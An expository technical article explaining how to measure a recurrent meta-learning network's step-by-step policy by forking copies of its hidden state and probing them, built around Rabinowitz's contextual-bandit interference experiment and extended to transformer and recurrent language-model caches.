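# Measuring a recurrent network's effective policy by probing forked copies

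## Networks that learn during an episode, and what a record of their behaviour leaves out

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Because the hidden state depends on everything that has arrived so far, the same input can produce different outputs early and late in the sequence, even if the network's weights don't change. Watching a run shows how the network responded to the input that arrived at each step, but doesn't directly show how it would have responded to a different one. To find out, one can copy the network mid-run, including its hidden state, and try other inputs on the copies. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, used this method to follow, step by step, how trained recurrent networks learn a new task.

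### Fixed weights, changing state

Two equations describe how a recurrent network runs. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write them as

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

$$s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, and $y_t$ is the output, which for a network that acts gives a probability for each available action. The first equation produces the output, and the second produces the hidden state for the next step. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine both $f$ and $g$. After training, the weights are fixed and the hidden state is the only thing inside the network that changes.

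An episode is one run on one task, and the hidden state starts every episode from the same value. Because the weights are also fixed, the output at step $t$ depends only on the inputs up to step $t$. Any change in the network's response to a given input during the episode therefore comes from the hidden state. Rabinowitz's networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory, a common recurrent design) with 64 units. An LSTM carries two numbers per unit from step to step, and "hidden state" here means both.

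Recurrent designs are still in use. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as ubiquitous in tasks where a network must gather information as it goes, but calls the reasons for their success "poorly understood". Its experiments include the newer Mamba architecture.

### Learning that happens in the state

Training a network on a single task stores the solution in its weights. Meta-learning trains the network on a family of tasks instead. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a new task and resets the hidden state. The network runs for a set number of steps, and the program adjusts the weights to increase the reward per episode. The weights cannot store the solution to the current task because the task changes with each episode. Training therefore favours weights that let the network accumulate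 evidence about the current task in its hidden state and use it to choose outputs.

These networks learn in two ways, at very different speeds. Outer learning changes the weights across episodes, while inner learning changes the hidden state within one episode and leaves the weights fixed. People dispute whether inner learning counts as learning. Rabinowitz used two billion episodes of outer training in his experiment with reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards instead of from correct answers. The trained networks could then learn a new task within an episode of 100 steps.

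The idea of a network that learns during an episode is older than the terms now used for it. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trace their version to work that Hochreiter and colleagues published in 2001. That work trained a recurrent network on a series of related regression problems. At each step, the network received a value of x, for which it had to predict y, and the correct y for the previous x. After enough training, it could improve at a new problem even with its weights fixed.

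Wang and colleagues applied the scheme to reinforcement learning. Their simplest task was a two-armed bandit, in which each of two actions gives a reward with its own unknown probability, redrawn for every episode. They trained an LSTM for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, froze its weights by setting the learning rate to zero, and ran it on 300 new bandits. The frozen network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods, but more than the Gittins index, used as the optimal benchmark.

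Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) had much the same idea in the same year, in *RL²*, which Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in their survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, count as the first landmark of memory-based meta-learning. (What Duan and colleagues call a trial is an episode here, the stretch between two resets of the hidden state.) On bandits with five arms and 100 pulls, their network collected an average reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, at 438.9 against 463.7. The same architecture matched the index when trained to imitate its choices directly, so the shortfall came from the outer learning rather than from a limit on what the hidden state could do.

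Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that when a network improves with its weights frozen, the improvement must come from its changing activity, because the algorithm that tuned the weights is no longer changing them. They also estimated how fast that activity adapts. On a bandit task that alternated between stable and volatile payout probabilities, the network behaved as though its learning rate were orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 that the outer algorithm used on the weights.

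Researchers now study the same effect outside recurrent networks, where it is called in-context reinforcement learning. *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a paper on transformers, lists RL² among the early examples. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the idea to large language models. These models adapt without parameter updates, and they keep a transcript of their earlier attempts instead of a recurrent network's hidden state.

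### Why the last action and reward come back as inputs

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the reward, and the network doesn't need to receive it. During an episode with frozen weights, that algorithm does nothing, so the reward can only have an effect if the network receives it as an input. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that the task's identity is hidden and includes an unknown reward function, which the network needs sampled rewards to learn about. Wang and colleagues tested the need for this input by removing only the reward from their bandit network's inputs, and performance fell to chance.

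The network must also receive its previous action as an input. The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a random draw outside it picks the action. Unless the program feeds the result of that draw back in, the hidden state doesn't record which action the reward followed. A reward for an unknown action provides little evidence while the probabilities are still spread out.

### Five contexts, five actions

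In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context at every step, picks an action, and gets a reward that depends on both. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) used a simple version with K contexts and n actions, in which the one correct action in each context gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Rabinowitz used five contexts and five actions and made the rewards noisy. The correct action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a wrong one does so with probability 0.2, so choosing at random averages 0.32 per step and always choosing correctly averages 0.8.

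The program picks the context at random at each step, so each one comes up about 20 times in 100 steps. For the recurrent networks, it also draws the correct action for each context independently at the start of each episode, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible tasks. The input at each step is the current context, the previous action and the previous reward. It doesn't include the previous context, so the network has to carry that over from the step before in its hidden state to match the reward to the right context.

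The best possible behaviour in such a task is that of a Bayes-optimal learner, which starts from the true distribution of tasks, updates on the evidence by the rules of probability, and always takes an action with the highest expected total future reward, assuming it will also choose optimally afterwards. If the learner only makes predictions, it instead averages the possible tasks' predictions, weighting each by its task's probability given the evidence. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after h heads and k tails the optimal probability for heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(h + k + 2). The order of the tosses does not matter, so the predictor only needs to remember the two counts.

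The calculation for the five-by-five bandit is nearly as short. Before any evidence, each action has a 0.2 chance of being the correct one in context 2. Suppose the learner tries action 4 there and gets a reward. A reward is four times as likely if action 4 is correct as if it is not, so the chance that it is correct rises to 0.5. A second reward would raise it to 0.8. If the first try had given no reward, the chance would have fallen to about 0.06. The probabilities for the other four contexts do not change, because the program drew their correct actions independently.

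The optimal choice can also be to give up immediate reward for information. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, one arm gave a reward of at most 1 but revealed which of ten other arms gave a reward of 5, and the trained network pulled the informative arm first.

Ortega and colleagues explain why outer learning pushes a network towards Bayes-optimal behaviour. The training program draws tasks at random, so among all the episodes that share a given history, each task appears in the proportion that Bayes' rule would assign to it. Weights that perform as well as possible on average over those episodes therefore produce Bayes-optimal behaviour. How close a particular network gets has to be measured. Mikulik and colleagues compared trained LSTMs with the known optimal solutions on 14 small prediction and bandit tasks and found the behaviour virtually indistinguishable.

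### One entry in a table of twenty-five

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a trained recurrent network keeps its contexts separate, as it should according to the Bayesian calculation. The obvious source is the log of an episode, where the entry for step 30 might be context 2, action 4, reward 1.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For this task it is a table with five rows, one per context, and five probabilities in each row. In a recurrent network the table depends on the hidden state. The network's effective policy at step $t$ is the table produced by evaluating $f$ in the first equation for each of the five contexts, with $s_{t-1}$, the previous action and the previous reward held fixed. The log of step 30 shows that the network chose action 4 in context 2. This concerns only one of the table's 25 entries and doesn't determine its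 value, since the probability of that action could have been 0.99 or 0.3. An experimenter who also saves the output probabilities recovers the whole row for context 2, but not the other four rows.

Later observations cannot fill in the rows missing from an earlier step's table. Context 5 may appear at step 33, but by then three more inputs have changed the hidden state, so the row observed belongs to the table for step 33.

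Pooling many episodes creates a different problem because it mixes their histories. Each step has 50 possible outcomes (five contexts, five actions, reward or none), so there are about 10¹⁷ possible histories after ten steps, and two recorded episodes will almost never share one. An average over episodes at step 30 therefore describes typical progress, but it cannot show whether a reward in context 2 shifted the probabilities in context 5 in a particular episode.

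A network without memory poses no such problem. Rabinowitz's comparison case was a single layer with the policy

$$\pi(a \mid c) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wc + b)$$

where $c$ marks the context with a 1 in one of five positions and a 0 in the rest, $W$ and $b$ are the weights, and softmax turns five numbers into five probabilities that add up to 1. This network learns a single bandit task, slowly, through changes to $W$ and $b$, and at any moment of training its policy depends on their current values alone. Rabinowitz could therefore track the entire table at every training step. It makes no difference in what order one puts in the five contexts, because no trace of the first remains in the network when the second goes in.

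The recurrent network's weights alone do not give such a table, because they are the same at step 1 and step 100 while the behaviour is different. The experimenter needs to know what the network would have done in the other four contexts, given its hidden state at a given step, but putting those contexts through the running network would change that hidden state.

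## How the network is copied and questioned at each step

The experimenter can avoid changing the running network by giving the other contexts to copies of it. A copy with the same weights and hidden state produces the output that the original would have produced for the same input, and changes to the copy's hidden state don't affect the original. Programmers call this copying "forking". A probe is an input that the experimenter gives to a forked copy to record its response.

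### The procedure

When step $t$ begins, the original has the hidden state $s_{t-1}$, and the program knows the previous action $a_{t-1}$ and the reward $r_{t-1}$ that followed it. The program saves the hidden state. For each context $c$, it runs a copy on the input $(c, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$, writes down the copy's action probabilities as one row of a table, and throws away the copy's new hidden state. Then it gives the original its real input, with the context that the task has drawn, and the episode moves on to the next step. The finished table is the effective policy at step $t$:

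$$\pi_t(a \mid c) = f\big((c, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}),\, s_{t-1}\big)_a$$

Here $f$ is the function from the first section that turns an input and a hidden state into a list of action probabilities, and the subscript $a$ picks the entry for action $a$. In code, the whole measurement is one extra loop:

```
s = initial_state()
a_prev, r_prev = 0, 0
for t in 1..100:
    for c in 1..5:
        probs, unused = network((c, a_prev, r_prev), copy(s))
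        table[t][c] = probs
    c_real = draw_context()
    probs, s = network((c_real, a_prev, r_prev), s)
    a_prev = draw_action(probs)
    r_prev = draw_reward(c_real, a_prev)
```

Only the second call to the network assigns a new value to `s`. At the first step there is no previous action or reward, so the program enters zeros, as Rabinowitz did for the missing previous target in his linear regression experiment.

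For the bandit, Rabinowitz forked the LSTM at each time step and probed the copies with all possible contexts. He doesn't mention the previous action and reward, but he probably kept both at their actual values, because he calls the method analogous to the one in his regression experiments, where all the probes at a given step shared one fixed sequence of earlier observations.

Each probe includes the actual previous action $a_{t-1}$ and its reward because the saved hidden state contains neither. The network computes $s_{t-1}$ before the program draws $a_{t-1}$, and it receives the action and reward only with the next input. A probe without them would test a network that lacked its latest evidence, and the table would lag a step behind. The experimenter could also vary the action and reward. With five actions and two possible rewards there are ten combinations, so a step would need 50 probes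 instead of five. But 45 of those would describe a past that didn't happen, and their results would show how the network responds to different evidence rather than what its policy is now.

An LSTM's state consists of two lists of numbers, and a fork must copy both. The documentation for PyTorch's *LSTMCell*, a widely used implementation, shows that the cell takes them as a pair and returns an updated pair. If the program omits the pair, PyTorch fills in zeros, and the probe measures a network with no memory of the episode. PyTorch also accepts several inputs at once, so the program can run the five contexts together as five rows, each with its own copy of the pair.

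### Four steps of an invented episode

The table below follows a made-up network through a small bandit with three contexts and three actions. Action 2 is correct in context 1, action 1 in context 2 and action 3 in context 3. Each block of three rows shows the effective policy at one step. The number in bold is the probability of the action the program then drew. An ordinary log would contain a sample from only that cell.

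| Step | Context | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Real input and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| 1 | 2 | **0.33** | 0.33 | 0.33 | context 2, action 1, reward 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| 2 | 1 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.30 | context 1, action 1, reward 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 | |
| 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | |
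| 3 | 2 | **0.62** | 0.19 | 0.19 | context 2, action 1, reward 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | |
| 4 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 | |
| 4 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.29 | **0.29** | context 3, action 3, reward 1 |

Someone with only the log would see four entries, three of them rewarded. The last entry looks especially good because the network got context 3 right the first time it came up.

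The full table shows that by step 4 the probability of the correct action in context 3 had fallen from 0.33 to 0.29, although context 3 had not yet appeared. Each reward for action 1 in context 2 had also made action 1 more likely in the other two contexts, where it is wrong. The success at step 4 was therefore luck. The same effect had raised the chance of the mistake at step 2 from 0.33 to 0.40. A learner that kept its contexts separate would have left the probabilities for context 3 at one third throughout.

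### The probability of the correct action

A table for every step is a lot of numbers, and most of them matter little to someone who wants to know how far the network has got. Rabinowitz kept one number from each row, the probability of the correct action:

$$q_c(t) = \pi_t(a_{\text{correct}}(c) \mid c)$$

The experimenter knows which action is correct because the program drew it. The network doesn't receive this information, and the probes can be run without it. The experimenter uses it only afterwards, when reading the table.

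The expected reward follows directly from the task's reward probabilities, 0.8 for the correct action and 0.2 for any other. If context $c$ arrives at step $t$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_c(t)] = 0.8\,q_c(t) + 0.2\,(1 - q_c(t)) = 0.2 + 0.6\,q_c(t)$$

The expected reward is 0.32 when $q_c$ is 0.2, as for random choice, and 0.8 when $q_c$ is 1, as for perfect choice. It rises linearly with $q_c$, so ranking the contexts by either one gives the same order. All contexts are equally likely at every step, so the expected reward for the step is the plain average over contexts, which is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the average of $q_c(t)$.

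In the invented episode, the average of $q_c$ goes from 0.33 to 0.42, 0.46 and 0.52, and the expected reward goes from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.47 and 0.51. Both rise at every step even though context 3 ended worse than it began, so a separate curve for each context is worth keeping.

One set of five probes gives the expected reward at a step without any sampling error. The actual rewards are much noisier. Each is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.47 near chance, so estimating the expected reward from them with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,200 rewards, all from a network in the same state.

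### What the probes cost

Probing five contexts at each of 100 steps takes 500 network evaluations per episode, in addition to the 100 that the episode itself needs. Rabinowitz's appendix gives the episode length as 125 steps, which would make it 625. One of the five probes always uses the context that the original network then receives, so its row should match the original's output. Comparing the two checks the program at every step.

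Probing a network of this size takes negligible compute. If the input has five numbers for the context, five for the previous action and one for the reward, an LSTM with 64 units has about 19,000 weights between its inputs and its state. The 500 evaluations take roughly ten million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Rabinowitz averaged over 2,000 episodes for each trained network, which makes a million probes. Training each network took at least 200 billion steps.

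The count grows in proportion to the number of contexts, so the method suits tasks with few possible inputs. If the input is continuous, the experimenter can't list every value and has to choose a sample of probes.

A program can rebuild the hidden state instead of saving it. The update from one hidden state to the next is deterministic, so a fresh copy given the same inputs in the same order reaches the same state. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (Shirokikh and Nikolenko, 2026) states that, for recurrent language models, resuming from an exact saved state and processing the remaining inputs gives the same state as starting again from the beginning. It also reports identical outputs in experiments. Replaying is slower, though, because restarting the network for every probe would take 25,250 evaluations for a 100-step episode instead of 500.

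Someone who has the weights and the log of contexts, actions and rewards can therefore recover the tables long after the episode ends, as long as the replay feeds in the recorded actions instead of drawing new ones.

### Same past, different input

Rabinowitz calls his probes counterfactual, and the term is strictly correct for the bandit network. The probes show what the network would have output if the context at step $t$ had been different and everything before it had been the same. The five copies share their weights and their entire past, so any difference between their outputs comes from the context, provided that the copies are exact and the network uses no random numbers internally.

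The alternative contexts are also realistic inputs. The program draws each context at random, regardless of what came before, so the network could have received any of the five at that step.

Experiments on animals and people cannot show how one subject, in the same state, would respond to each of two stimuli. Suppose a psychologist has played a rat a high tone on trial 30 and wants to know what it would have done on hearing a low one. The psychologist can play the low tone on trial 31, but by then the rat may have learned from trial 30. A second rat could hear the low tone on its own trial 30, but it is a different animal with a different history. The psychologist could ask a person what they would have done, but the answer would depend on how well they can predict themselves, and the question may change how they act next.

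The counterfactual covers only the network's output at that step. The program doesn't draw an action or a reward for the copies, so the table doesn't show how the episode would have continued if context 5 had arrived.

### Pooling episodes and testing the original

The experimenter could instead average many ordinary episodes. This would eventually fill every row of the table, but it would mix different histories, as the first section explained. Psychologists have long known that averaging causes a similar problem with learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, cites psychologist William Estes's warning that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. People may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, and the average then mixes those who have the rule with those who don't. *Slow or sudden*,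 a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces this criticism back to the 1930s and adds that averaging across animals hides how quickly many of them go from novice to expert.

Averaging over episodes can make sudden learning look gradual. Suppose that in every episode the probability of the correct action in context 2 jumps from 0.2 to 1 at a single step, and that the jump is equally likely to come at any of the 100 steps. The average over episodes then climbs in a straight line and passes 0.6 halfway through, although the probability is never 0.6 in any episode. Forking would show the jump in each episode. Rabinowitz also averaged over episodes, but he first measured $q_c(t)$ separately in each one, so he could put the contexts in the order that episode's network had learned them before averaging.

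The other shortcut is to test the original network and carry on without restoring its hidden state. This changes the policy that the experimenter is trying to measure. Take the ideal learner from the first section, which has had one reward for action 4 in context 2 and now gives that action a 0.5 chance of being correct. The experimenter tests it on context 2, and it picks action 4. The next input has to include a reward value for that choice, and the program enters 0 because the test gave no reward. The learner treats this as evidence against action 4, and the chance falls back to 0.2, its value before the first reward.

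Giving real rewards for the tests doesn't solve the problem, because the network then learns from them. Five tests before each real step would also stretch an episode of 100 steps to 600, far longer than any episode in its training. And the order of the tests would matter, because each would start from the hidden state left by the previous one.

A programmer can easily miss this mistake. In *How to cache common instruction prompt*, a thread on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, a contributor warns users not to run a language model twice from the same saved memory. Generating text modifies that memory in place, so the second run would start from whatever the first had left there. Such errors can be detected by running the same episode with and without probes, from the same random seed, and checking that the real steps match. This test works only if the probes don't use up random numbers.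 In the procedure above they don't, because the program records the copies' probabilities and draws an action only for the original.

### Forking a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer computes lists of numbers called keys and values for each token. Its output at any point depends on the keys and values of all the tokens so far, not on a hidden state that each new input overwrites. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid computing them again for every new token.

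A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two texts with the same beginning have the same cache for that beginning. *SGLang* (2023) points this out in describing a system for running programs that call a language model many times. Forking a transformer therefore means processing the shared history once and then adding a different continuation to each copy of the cache. The example code in Hugging Face's programming guide *Cache strategies* runs the model once on the shared opening, makes a full copy of the cache for each prompt, and generates from that copy.

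The bandit measurement applies directly if the transformer receives the episode as a sequence. The five copies share a history that ends with the previous action and reward, and they differ only in the context that comes next. This history replaces $s_{t-1}$ in the definition of the effective policy.

The copies don't need separate memory for the history, because nothing overwrites it. The serving system vLLM, introduced in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), has a fork operation that creates a new sequence from an existing one. vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and several sequences can share a block. When one of them has to write to a shared block, vLLM copies only that block. Five probes on a history of thousands of tokens therefore need only a few extra blocks. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), a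 survey, says that with this kind of sharing, parallel samples take almost no extra memory.

Programs that call language models already fork them for other purposes. The running example in *SGLang* is a program that gives a model an image and an essay about it, forks the conversation into three copies, and asks each copy to assess the essay on a different dimension. As in Rabinowitz's measurement, the copies share the same history and each gets a different final question. However, the program merges the three judgments and continues from them, whereas a probe's result is never fed back to the original network.

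### Recurrent language models

Some newer language models are recurrent. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) count a model as recurrent if it processes a sequence in order and can generate text with fixed memory, in time proportional to the text's length. They studied two such designs, Mamba and RWKV. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) presents a later version of RWKV with constant memory use and constant time per token.

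The update rule shows why the memory doesn't grow. Wang and Wang (2026), in *FrontierReplay*, write the rule for the design called Mamba-2 as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The state $S$ is a table of numbers. At each token the model shrinks the old contents by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 and adds a new table of the same size, built from the lists $v_t$ and $k_t$ that it computes for the token. The new state replaces the old one and is the same size, so copying it takes the same amount of work after a hundred tokens as after a hundred thousand. As with the LSTM, a fork must also include a less obvious part, which here is the short window of recent inputs that these layers keep.

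Rabinowitz's LSTM carried a state of 128 numbers, about half a kilobyte at the usual precision. Wang and Wang measured states of 49.1 MiB for Qwen3.5-9B and 66.9 MiB for Falcon-H1-7B. The Falcon state is more than 100,000 times as large as the LSTM's. Even so, five copies of the Qwen state take only about 245 MiB, which is little for a modern graphics processor.

Forking a recurrent network takes less memory than forking a transformer only when the history is long enough. Both models are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with the attention layers of a transformer, so one can compare the two kinds of memory inside a single model. In vLLM, one saved recurrent state of Qwen3.5-9B takes up as many bytes as the attention cache for a block of 528 tokens, so for a short history the recurrent state is the larger of the two. A fork of a hybrid needs both, since the recurrent state doesn't contain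 what the attention layers use.

Recurrent models are harder than transformers to probe after an episode has ended. An experimenter who has run a transformer to the end of an episode can cut its attention cache back to step 30 and fork it there. *Marconi* (2024), a paper on reusing the memory of hybrid models, notes that recurrent layers update their states in place, so a state cannot be rolled back to represent an earlier part of the sequence. To fork a recurrent model at step 30, the experimenter has to save a copy of the state when the run reaches that step or process the inputs again.

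Saving the network's state at every token of a long text would fill the memory quickly, and an experimenter may not know in advance which steps will be interesting. Shirokikh and Nikolenko worked out how to space a limited number of saved states. If every position is equally likely to be needed, even spacing is best, and with $M$ saved states over $N$ tokens, the average distance back to the nearest one is about $N / (2(M+1))$. With 10,000 tokens and 99 saved states, reaching an arbitrary step requires reprocessing about 50 tokens on average and 100 at most.

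The reprocessing can also skip most of the model. Wang and Wang logged the inputs to the recurrent layers and used the log to recompute only the state updates, which took 6 to 37 times less computation per token than rerunning the whole model. The resulting states were bit-for-bit identical to those of an uninterrupted run.

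## The contextual bandit experiment

In spring 2019, a few weeks before Rabinowitz's paper, Schaul and colleagues described a problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. A network that trains on several contexts at once tends to master one first, which slows its learning in the others. Rabinowitz forked his recurrent networks to test whether the same thing happens when learning takes place in the hidden state.

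### How success in one context slows the others

The slowdown occurs even in a very simple network, the single layer softmax(*Wc* + *b*). Because $c$ contains a single 1, $Wc$ is the column of $W$ for the current context, with one number per action. Training in other contexts doesn't change that column. The bias $b$ also has one number per action, but the network uses the same $b$ in every context, so changing it changes the policy in all of them.

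Suppose all the weights start at zero, so each of the five actions has a probability of 0.2. Rewards for action 1 in context A then raise that action's entry by 1, relative to the other actions, in both $W$ and $b$. In context A, the probability of action 1 rises to 0.65. In context B, only the change in $b$ applies, which raises the probability of action 1 to 0.40 and lowers that of every other action to 0.15. If the correct action in context B is action 2, the network now picks it less often than before training.

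Good examples from context B would soon repair this, but the network has to produce them itself. Both papers used REINFORCE, a training algorithm that makes an action the network has tried more probable in proportion to the reward it earned. If only the correct action earns a reward, the network gets a useful example on 15% of its visits to a context where that action has a probability of 0.15, but on only 1% of visits where the probability is 0.01, so a context that has fallen further behind catches up more slowly.

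For two contexts and two actions, Schaul and colleagues worked out the whole process. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the probabilities of the correct action in each context, and the two correct actions differ, then $J_1$ changes at the rate

$$\dot J_1 = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2, \qquad g_k = J_k(1-J_k)$$

The factor $g_k$ shrinks to zero as $J_k$ nears 0 or 1. In the equation for $J_1$, the first term is learning in context 1, and the second is the damage that learning in context 2 does through the shared bias. The equation for $J_2$ is the same with the contexts swapped. At $J_1 = 0.1$ and $J_2 = 0.3$, $J_1$ changes at a rate of about −0.003 and $J_2$ at about +0.069, so context 1 gets worse even though the network is constantly training on it. Schaul and colleagues call this winner-take-all. The damage stops once $J_2$ gets close to 1, but by then $J_1$ is very small. Its learning term contains $J_1^2$,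 so it recovers slowly, which produces a long plateau in the learning curve. The paper's name for the phenomenon is "ray interference".

They also removed the two causes one at a time. Without the shared bias, or with a separate network for each context, the damage term disappears. If the network instead learns from the right answers (supervised learning) or from actions chosen at random, the contexts still pull the bias in opposite directions, but the plateaus disappear because the supply of useful examples no longer depends on the network's performance. With eight contexts and the original on-policy training, in which the network learns from its own choices, a typical run learned about three contexts and then got stuck. It learned most of the rest one at a time, after plateaus that grew exponentially longer.

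### Two kinds of learner on one kind of task

Rabinowitz began by reproducing the effect with the same single-layer network. His task was the noisy five-by-five bandit, with reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but here each context had a different correct action, so the contexts always conflicted. The noise makes the average update 0.6 times as large without changing its direction, because the expected reward rises only 0.6 times as fast as *q*, the probability of the correct action. He trained the network on batches of 200 examples and averaged over 50 runs. For comparison, he also trained a separate network for each context, which rules out interference.

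The meta-learner was the 64-unit LSTM, which he also trained with REINFORCE. He then used forked copies to measure *q* over 2,000 episodes, and repeated the experiment with 15 independently trained networks. As with the ordinary learner, he compared the results with those of separate meta-learners, one per context.

The paper is inconsistent on two details. The episode length is 100 steps in the main text but 125 in the appendix. The appendix also says that the ordinary learner was trained until its expected reward reached 0.98, which is impossible when even perfect choices earn 0.8 on average. That rule would fit a noise-free version of the task with rewards of 1 and 0. Rabinowitz also ran that version and says the results were qualitatively identical. Neither detail changes the main comparison, though the episode length matters for a question discussed below about the end of the episode.

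To summarise the curves, Rabinowitz ranked the five contexts in each run by their average *q* over the run, treating the highest as the first learned and the lowest as the fifth. He then counted the steps each took to reach a given threshold. The table gives the time for the fifth context as a multiple of the time for the first.

| | One network for all contexts | A separate network for each context |
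|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | about 400 | about 2 |
| Meta-learner | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Sharing one network makes the gap about 200 times as large for the ordinary learner and about 1.1 times as large for the meta-learner. A Bayes-optimal learner would show no difference, because it would know from the start that the contexts are independent. Rabinowitz concludes that the trained LSTMs do not experience the interference. The meta-learner's increase of roughly 10% might reflect slight interference, or it might come from tracking five contexts with the 64 units that each separate network uses for one. The paper gives no margin of error for the two ratios, so the increase could also be due to chance.

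### Interference early in outer training

The LSTM learns to keep contexts apart during outer training, so its architecture alone doesn't prevent interference. Rabinowitz repeated the measurement at several stages of outer training and found significant interference between contexts early on. The interference faded as training went on, until the curves for the shared and separate networks were nearly identical.

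The outer learning may not suffer from the ordinary learner's problem. Rabinowitz warns against comparing the two directly, because the outer algorithm is learning to solve bandits in general while the ordinary learner is solving a single one. Still, uneven progress seems common in outer training. When Mikulik and colleagues tracked LSTMs on prediction tasks and two-armed bandits, the networks approached Bayes-optimal behaviour at different rates in different parts of the episode. They compare this with Rabinowitz's nonlinear regression experiment, where outer learning was also staggered.

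What the network learns about contexts also depends on the tasks it gets. Rabinowitz drew the meta-learner's correct actions independently, so any influence of one context on another is a mistake. Suppose he had instead used only tasks in which every action is correct in exactly one context, as in the ordinary learner's tasks. A single reward for action 4 in context 2 would then lower the chance that action 4 is correct in context 5 from 0.2 to 0.125. An optimal learner would use that information, so a probe would show its row for context 5 changing after the reward in context 2. This change would look just like interference, even though the learner had made a correct inference.

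This also means that the two learners in the table faced different mixes of tasks. Of the meta-learner's 3,125 possible tasks, only 120 give every context a different correct action. In the other 96% of episodes, at least two contexts have the same correct action, so a shared bias would help those contexts instead of hurting them. To match the conditions, one could repeat the analysis on only the episodes with no shared correct actions, which would be about 77 of 2,000 random episodes.

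### A gap that sorting creates

The meta-learner took 4.3 times as long to learn the fifth context as the first, but this gap alone doesn't show interference. The contexts arrive in random order, and Rabinowitz sorted them afterwards by how early the network had learned them, which would produce a gap even in a perfect learner.

The network cannot learn anything specific to a context before that context first appears. With five equally likely contexts, the first appears at step 1. Each step after that has a 4/5 chance of bringing a second context, so the second takes another 5/4 steps on average. The third then takes another 5/3, the fourth 5/2 and the fifth 5. On average, the contexts therefore first appear at steps 1, 2.25, 3.92, 6.42 and 11.42. A learner that needed to see each context only once would take about 11.4 times as many steps to learn the last context as the first, even without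 interference.

Learning a context takes more than one visit, and the ratio shrinks as more visits are required because chance evens out. If a context counted as learned on its second visit, the first would be learned after 3.5 steps on average and the last after 19.0, a ratio of 5.4. With three visits, the averages are 6.6 and 26.0, a ratio of 3.9. This ratio equals Rabinowitz's figure for separate networks partly by luck, since the number of visits a network needs depends on the rewards it happens to get. Still, the calculation shows that the random schedule alone can create a gap of the size he measured.

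The conclusion therefore depends on the comparison with separate networks. Separate networks also have contexts that come up late and contexts where the first few guesses fail, and the analysis sorts them in the same way. But these networks share no weights or hidden state, so one context can't affect another. If the shared network has about the same gap, interference isn't needed to explain it. This holds only if the separate meta-learners encountered their contexts on the same kind of random schedule, which the paper doesn't specify.

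This problem affects the ordinary learner much less, because a batch of 200 examples contains about 40 from each context, so every context appears early. Sorting still picks out good and bad luck in the starting weights and the rewards. That probably explains why even the separate learners had a ratio of about 2, but such luck could not produce a ratio near 400.

### Effects that the ratio would miss

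The ratio compares the fifth context with the first, so it would not show interference that slowed learning equally in all five. Checking for that requires comparing the learning curves of the shared and separate networks. Rabinowitz plots these curves and describes the networks as learning in a near-identical manner at the end of outer training.

Averaging over tasks can hide an effect that is present in every episode. Suppose the meta-learner had something like a shared bias, so that a reward for action 4 in context 2 made action 4 a little more likely in context 5. Because the correct actions are drawn independently, action 4 is also correct in context 5 a fifth of the time. Starting from equal probabilities, a small increase δ in action 4's number raises *q* for context 5 by 0.16δ if action 4 is correct there and lowers it by 0.04δ if it is not. The average change is 0.2 × 0.16δ − 0.8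 × 0.04δ, which is zero, so an unsorted average of *q* early in the episode would not show the bias.

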